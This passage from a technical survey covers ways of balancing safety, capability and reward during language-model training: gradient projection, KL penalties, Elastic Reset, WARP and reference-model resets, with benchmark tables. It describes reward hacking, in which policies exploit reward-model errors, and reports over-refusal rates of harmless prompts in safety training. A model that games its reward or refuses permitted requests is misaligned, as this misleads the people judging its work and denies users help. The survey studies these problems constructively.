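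SafeGrad also changes the safety loss, so projection may not account for all of its improvement. Mixing and Lisa train on fixed safe answers, whereas SafeGrad minimises the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on the safety prompts. This gives the model a target probability for every possible next word instead of a single correct word.

SafeGrad always prioritizes safety over the user task. *NeuronGuard* (2026) found negative inner products between the safety and user-task gradients in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. Whenever the two gradients conflict, it corrects one of them at random, so neither objective always takes priority.

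Other methods use projection to protect capability while a developer trains for safety. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, introduced OGPSA, which computes gradients on a few small sets of general data and removes from each safety gradient the components along those directions. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the protected directions, the safety gradient g becomes

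g − U(Uᵀg)

Unlike SafeGrad, OGPSA removes these components even when they would help. The table shows its results for SFT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. StrongReject tests whether the model refuses harmful requests, and IFEval tests whether it follows instructions.

| Training | StrongReject | IFEval | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 64.3 | – |
| Safety data only | 90.5 | 57.3 | 1 h 49 min |
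| Safety and general data mixed | 70.4 | 53.4 | 4 h 5 min |
| OGPSA | 87.4 | 63.0 | 2 h 56 min |

The experiment tested only one mixture, which did poorly on every measure. It contained 10,000 safety examples and 10,000 general examples, but the general examples were much longer and supplied about 84% of the tokens. If the loss weighted every token equally, the safety examples made up only a small share of the training. A mixture with equal numbers of safety and general tokens might have produced a considerably safer model.

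OGPSA also shows that protected directions go out of date quickly. In a DPO run, recomputing them every five steps kept the model's score on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, at 3.35, close to the original 3.33. Computing them only once, at the start, left the score at 1.50, no better than DPO without protection. A developer therefore can't save the important directions at the end of one phase and rely on them throughout the next. Projection needs gradients from the other objective at regular intervals, which makes it less simple than plain alternation.

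Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, combine mixing and projection in RL for reasoning models. Every update uses safety problems, reasoning problems and harmless requests. When the safety gradient opposes the reasoning gradient, the method removes the opposing component. An ablation on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model tests the two parts separately:

| Version | StrongReject | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
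|---|---|---|---|
| Without mixed data | 98.3 | 90.6 | 30.1 |
| Without projection | 98.9 | 90.6 | 32.5 |
| Full method | 99.6 | 93.1 | 33.7 |

According to the paper, projection effectively eliminates the loss in reasoning ability caused by safety training. The full method matches the original model on MATH-500 (92.8), but on the programming test LiveCodeBench it scored six points below the original's 39.8. Projection raised the score on that test by only 1.2 points, which is probably two problems, since all the reported scores are multiples of 1/166.

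Including harmless requests in the safety training reduced the model's refusals of harmless prompts from 47.7% to 22.3%, averaged over three tests, but also lowered its average safety score from 99.0 to 96.1. A DeepSeek model without this safety training refused 4.7% of harmless prompts. Schedules that alternate only between harmful requests and ordinary tasks have no examples that directly teach the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

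### KL penalties and earlier safeguards

Azarbal and colleagues made the fairest comparison of these approaches by giving seven methods the same small set of alignment examples. In the medical-advice experiment, DPO on aligned and misaligned answers and a KL penalty gave the best trade-offs. The KL penalty kept the model's predictions on the alignment examples close to its original ones, whereas a proximal term restricts the weights.

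In a second experiment, Gemma-2b learned to find greatest common divisors from conversations in which users proposed only correct answers. It became better at mathematics but also began to agree with wrong answers. Gradient projection gave the best result here, though the six runs varied widely.

A commenter was surprised that the KL penalty did so much better than mixing. If the original model had written the alignment answers, training on them should have a similar effect to the penalty. So part of the difference may come from who wrote the answers, which also helps explain why RL forgets less than SFT.

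KL penalties don't always work. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1 on a series of tasks, and attacks then succeeded 43.6% of the time with a KL penalty and 44.2% without one. Dropping the training examples with the largest gradients reduced the rate to 18.3%. This penalty may have had little effect because it covered only the user's prompts, not harmful ones.

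The selection result also supports Zhao and colleagues' case for filtering. Because their model relearned its bias in every user phase, they argue for removing unsafe examples before training. They also suggest that ForgetFilter could be scaled up to clean pretraining data, but they did not test this. Cleaner pretraining might leave a model with less unsafe behaviour to recover, but the model could still learn such behaviour from harmful examples in later user data.

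Every method that replays safety data requires the developer to have some. *GR-SAP* (2026) points out that the original alignment data are often unavailable, even for open models, and substitutes generated data.

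## Reward training with periodic regularisation or resets

An ordinary KL penalty acts at every step, pulling the policy towards a reference while the reward pushes it away. A schedule can instead train the model on reward for a while, then pull it back or change what restrains it. Some methods move the weights back towards an earlier copy of the model. Others leave the weights alone and update the reference to match the current model, which lets the model drift further. An older method from game-playing agents uses a penalty to hold the policy still while the network learns something else.

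### Phasic Policy Gradient

A game-playing agent usually learns a policy, which chooses actions, and a value function, which predicts future reward. The advantage A measures how much better an action turned out than the value function predicted. The policy and value function can share a network, because both need to recognise the same objects on the screen, but then their gradients can interfere. The standard algorithm, PPO, minimises a weighted sum of the two losses, which is mixed training. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) alternates between objectives instead.

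In the policy phase, the policy network maximises the average of

min( r·A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2)·A )

plus a small bonus for varied actions. Here r is the probability of an action under the current policy, divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. The clip function limits r to the range from 0.8 to 1.2, so an update gains nothing by making a good action more than 20% likelier. A separate network learns the value function in the meantime.

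In the auxiliary phase, the policy network minimises the average of

½·(V(s) − target)² + β·KL(π_old ‖ π)

V(s) is an extra output that predicts the value of situation s, and π_old is the policy at the start of the phase. The agent never uses V(s) to choose actions, but training it gives the policy network the features needed for value prediction. The second term, a cloning penalty, keeps the action probabilities close to those of π_old. Unlike Lisa's proximal term, this penalty allows large weight changes as long as the agent acts the same.

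By default, the policy phase makes one pass over each of 32 new batches of gameplay, and the auxiliary phase then makes six passes over all 32. At the default batch sizes, each cycle of two phases takes 256 gradient steps on the policy and 3,072 on the auxiliary loss. A full run of 100 million game steps has about 48 cycles.

On Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, the alternating agent learned from significantly less play than a carefully tuned PPO agent in nearly every game. Part of this gain comes from extra value training, which alternation makes possible. PPO did best with three passes over each batch, but the alternating agent needed only one policy pass, so PPO's extra passes probably helped only the value function. A version with one network, in which value gradients reached the shared weights only in the auxiliary phase, did almost as well, so the gain doesn't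 depend on having two networks.

Cobbe and colleagues also varied the policy phase from 2 to 32 batches, and performance suffered when auxiliary phases came too often. By default, the auxiliary phase lengthens in proportion to the policy phase. If the experiment kept this default, the split of steps between the two phases stayed the same, so the shorter period itself lowered performance. In the two-quadratic model, by contrast, a shorter period reduces the swing.

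They conjecture that every auxiliary phase disturbs the policy a little. The cloning penalty limits this disturbance however long a phase lasts, so the total harm would depend more on the number of phases than on the number of steps. This could explain why fewer, longer phases are better. The best frequency may also depend on the rest of the design. *DNA* (2022), a follow-up, runs separate policy, value and distillation phases on every batch, each with its own optimiser.

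### Elastic Reset

With language models, the reward often comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Its scores are reliable only for text similar to its training data. *Drift* here means the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. A policy that drifts too far can find bad answers that score highly, which is called reward hacking, and can also forget earlier abilities. A constant KL penalty limits drift but also limits how much reward the policy can gain.

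Elastic Reset, an algorithm from 2023, pulls the weights back at intervals:

1. Train with RL. After every step, update a running average of the weights, avg ← (1 − μ)·avg + μ·w, where μ is a small constant.
2. Every n steps, replace the model with the running average.
3. Replace the running average with the starting model, and continue.

The third step limits how far the model drifts from its starting weights. Suppose that RL moves the weights one unit further from the start per step, with μ = 0.01 and a reset every n = 100 steps. Training then approaches a cycle in which the weights are about 100 units from the start after each reset and 200 units just before the next. The range is about 18 to 68 units with resets every 50 steps, and about 840 to 1,040 with resets every 200. Without the third step, the distance would keep growing, because each reset would return the model only to a recent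 average.

In experiments with Elastic Reset, the model recovered quickly after resets and reached higher reward with less drift in the same number of steps. The method gave the best results so far on a small translation benchmark, beat every baseline on a task that rewards positive film reviews, and improved a technical question-answering chatbot built on LLaMA-7B.

Pulling the weights back towards their starting values reduces the model's divergence from the starting model by more than it reduces reward. For a small change δ in the weights, *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the divergence as approximately ½·δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. Halving the change therefore cuts the divergence to a quarter, but only halves a reward that grows in proportion to the change.

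This alone doesn't make a reset worthwhile. If the weights moved in a straight line, the reset would return them to a point they had already passed, and stopping there the first time would have worked just as well. Alternating between training and resets would only move the model back and forth along a single curve of reward against drift. The model can end at a better point only if the reset moves it off that curve. Averaging can do this because it cancels movements that add drift without adding reward.

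### WARP

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, make much heavier use of averaging. Each round of their method has three stages:

1. Train two copies of the model with RL, giving them the prompts in different orders. The KL penalty for each copy uses a running average of its own weights as the reference.
2. Merge the copies by spherical interpolation, which averages the directions of their changes but keeps the length.
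3. Move 30% of the way from the round's starting point to the merged model, and begin the next round there.

The third stage pulls the model back towards where it started the current round, not towards the original model. Each round keeps 30% of its movement, so drift from the original model can accumulate over many rounds. After the last round, a developer can choose any point between the original model and the final merged one.

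Ramé and colleagues found that the changes made by separate runs are almost perpendicular, which helps to explain why merging works. Suppose each of two runs moves one unit in a useful direction that both share and three units in a direction of its own that does nothing for the reward. The angle between the two changes is then 84°. If drift is the squared length of the change, each run has a drift of 1 + 9 = 10. A plain average keeps the full useful unit and reduces drift to 1 + 4.5 = 5.5. Spherical interpolation stretches this average back to the length of a single run's change, which raises the useful part to 1.35 units and returns drift to 10. Similarly, in the experiments, plain averaging mainly reduced drift, and spherical interpolation raised the reward with a slight increase in drift.

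The experiments used Gemma 7B and first compared different references for the KL penalty. With no penalty, reward rose very fast, but the divergence reached 200 within about 1,000 steps. A penalty towards the original model held the reward at about −0.62 with a weight of 0.1 and about −0.46 with a weight of 0.01. The running-average reference, with the same weight of 0.1, gave a better trade-off between reward and drift than any of these.

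Moving part of the way back then improved the trade-off further. At the same drift, the interpolated models had a higher reward than any checkpoint from the two RL runs that produced them. To check that the gain wasn't only reward hacking, Ramé and colleagues compared the models' answers with those of Mixtral 8x7B, another open model. A slightly better answer counts as 0.5, a better one as 1 and a much better one as 1.5.

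| Training | Average score against Mixtral |
|---|---|
| One RL run with a running-average reference | 0.07 |
| WARP, 1 round | 0.13 |
| WARP, 2 rounds | 0.16 |
| WARP, 3 rounds | 0.18 |
| WARP, 4 rounds | 0.16 |
| WARP, 5 rounds | 0.17 |

Most of the gain comes in the first round, and rounds after the third bring no further improvement. WARP also uses much more computation. Three rounds take 46,000 RL steps across all copies, compared with 9,000 for a single standard-length run, so the extra training may account for some of the improvement.

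### Moving the reference to the current model

Liu, Diao and colleagues introduced ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) in 2025. It periodically replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with a copy of the current model, without changing the current model's weights. The divergence then drops to zero, and the model can move away from the reference again.

Researchers reset the reference model because the KL penalty grows as the trained model improves. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites ProRL's observation that the KL term can come to dominate the loss and slow the updates. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), ProRL resets the reference when the reward stops rising, so its cycles have no fixed length.

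*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes using the same technique to fix training problems. When the experimenters extended their first run with unchanged settings, its score on Codeforces programming problems suddenly dropped. In other cases, progress stalled and the divergence spiked. Resetting the reference and the optimiser's state made training stable again, but because they reset both at once, it isn't clear how much resetting the reference helped. Resetting the optimiser can matter by itself, since training became less stable when Ji and colleagues kept their alternating schedule but stopped resetting the optimiser at each switch.

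The effect on drift follows from a standard formula. The policy that maximises the reward R minus β times the divergence from a reference is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(R(x, y)/β)

If every round of training reaches this optimum, and the reference moves to the new policy after each round, then after k rounds

π_k(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)·exp(k·R(x, y)/β)

This is the optimum for a single round with the weaker penalty β/k. For example, suppose β = 1 and a model gives good answers (reward 1) 10% of the time and bad answers (reward 0) otherwise. With a fixed reference, training settles at 23% good answers. With resets, the share reaches 94% after five rounds and keeps rising towards 100%. Resetting the reference therefore means that the penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total.

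Developers can also use a moving reference to limit how quickly a model changes. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards shorter reasoning, but warns that a model may forget how to reason if it shortens its answers too quickly. The paper adds a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, and updates the reference to the current model at regular intervals, so the model can change a lot over time, but only gradually.

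### Resets compared with a weaker penalty

Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resetting the reference does more than loosen the penalty, which a smaller β would also do. They trained the policy to summarise Reddit posts using a weak reward model's scores, and treated a stronger model's scores as the true reward. For Pythia-1B, no constant β did as well as resetting the reference every 200 steps. Keeping the reference constant and shrinking the penalty to β/2, β/3 and so on did better than a constant β but worse than resets.

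In one comparison, one run used a constant penalty of 0.06 and another used resets and a penalty of 0.3. After 1,200 steps, both had reached about the same score from the weaker reward model, as the formula predicts, but the run with resets had a significantly higher true reward.

Ackermann and colleagues explain this by the shape of the reward. Small changes to an answer should rarely change its true quality much, so if the reward model scores two very similar answers very differently, at least one score is probably wrong. Sharp peaks in the reward are therefore likely to be errors, and a policy that settles in a flat region should avoid many of them. In a run with resets, the gradient became large after each reset while the reward climbed quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, the region around the weights became flatter, and the reward model's error on the policy's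 own answers fell, so the next round started from a policy whose answers the reward model scored more accurately.

A theoretical argument by Huang and colleagues gives a different reason. They measure how easily a model finds the best answers by its *response coverage*,

C = average over prompts of 1/π(best answers | x)

which is roughly the number of attempts needed to get one, so lower is better. They construct a problem in which the starting model has C of at most 6, yet basic RL takes an exponentially long time to come close to the highest reward. The reward rises at every step, but the probability of the best answer shrinks until the model almost never produces it and has nothing to learn from. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't help. To allow a near-optimal policy at all, the penalty has to be weak, and a weak penalty takes effect only after the damage is done.

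With resets, the penalty can be strong, because each round needs only a small improvement. If every round finds its exact optimum, the gap to the highest possible reward after t rounds is at most

β·log C / t

Huang and colleagues prove nearly the same bound for rounds that come close enough to the optimum. On most prompts, the model also stays at least half as likely as the starting model to give a best answer. In the constructed problem, the number of steps needed to get within ε of the highest reward then grows at most like 1/ε³, up to logarithmic factors, instead of exponentially in 1/√ε. The theory assumes the reward is correct, so it doesn't cover reward hacking.

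The two explanations also differ on when to reset. In the theory, a round can end as soon as it is close to its optimum. Ackermann and colleagues found it important to keep training after the reward stopped rising, because the gradient shrinks only then. ProRL resets at about the point where the gradient would begin to shrink.

In experiments, the advantage of resets depends on the task. The table shows how often a judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer, with the penalty tuned separately for each method. AlpacaFarm is a set of general instructions.

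| Task and model | Constant KL penalty | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia-1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia-2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5-3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Resets helped greatly on three of the four summary models and made no clear difference on AlpacaFarm. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the AlpacaFarm experiment on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with three reward models, and the results averaged 30.4% with a constant penalty and 30.6% with resets. The AlpacaFarm runs were short, which may have hidden a benefit. If they also used 200 steps per reset, the 500-step runs with the smallest and largest models had at most two resets before the end, and early stopping could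 have removed even those.

Resets also made little difference to DPO, changing its win rate on summaries by less than two points in either direction. This fits the explanation based on flat regions, because DPO has no separate reward model whose errors the policy could exploit. Penalising large gradients directly gave the best result on AlpacaFarm for all three model sizes, including 59.2% for the largest, and needed no resets.

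### Whether prolonged training adds new abilities

ProRL makes a stronger claim in its title, that prolonged RL "expands reasoning boundaries". Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If RL only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, pass@1 should rise, but pass@k for a large k should not.

Experiments in 2026 support both sides. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, and concludes that RL does not expand a model's abilities. On a test of 30 problems, that drop would be a single problem, which is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 arithmetic problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all of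 them within 64 attempts. That training was short, though, and the paper finds that longer RL can add modest improvements in reasoning.

*Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked a trillion-parameter model during training. Pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing, so the model gained new solutions early and then became more reliable at finding them. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used controlled tasks and found real gains in pass@128 only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the RL problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do.

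These results concern long RL runs in general. A reset can keep such a run going after the penalty would have stopped it, but whether the model learns anything new in the extra steps seems to depend mainly on the problems it trains on.

### When a periodic pull does better than a constant one

How much restraint a model needs depends on how reliable its reward is. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K arithmetic with two kinds of reward, though they did not test resets in these experiments. When a program checked the answers, the 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 52.1% accuracy without a KL penalty and 44.2% with one. When a small language model judged the answers instead, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the judge's errors and ended at 1.9% without a penalty, compared with 55.5% with one. A moving reference is a compromise between no penalty and a constant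 one, so it should do best when the reward is fairly accurate. This fits the AlpacaFarm repeats, where resets beat the constant penalty with the most accurate of the three reward models (42.4% against 38.5%) and did slightly worse with the other two.

A periodic pull on the weights should help when separate stretches of training contain a lot of movement that doesn't increase the reward, because averaging removes that movement. The weight changes from WARP's separate runs are almost perpendicular to each other, which suggests that much of the movement is of this kind. But Ramé and colleagues point out that checkpoints from a single run are too similar for averaging them to achieve much. Elastic Reset averages within a single run, so it probably benefits less from averaging than methods that merge separate runs.

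With either kind of reset, the final model depends on when in the cycle training stops. In the example with resets every 100 steps, the weights are twice as far from the start just before a reset as just after it, so the divergence is about four times as large. A single comparison at a fixed number of steps can therefore make the same method look better or worse, depending on where that step falls in the cycle. Plotting reward against drift for many checkpoints, as Ramé and Ackermann do, avoids the problem.

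For WARP, the best place to stop is after the partial return, because the interpolated models have higher reward at the same drift. With a moving reference, the best place to stop is late in a round, because soon after a reset the gradient is still large and the reward model is less accurate. Ackermann and colleagues compared round lengths within 1,500 steps of training, and longer rounds generally gave a higher true reward for the same drift. They chose 200 steps because 400 took too much computation. The cyclical KL schedule for text autoencoders avoids a similar problem by ending every cycle with the penalty at full strength. In Phasic Policy Gradient, the stopping point should hardly matter, because the cloning penalty keeps the agent's behaviour nearly constant throughout the auxiliary phase.
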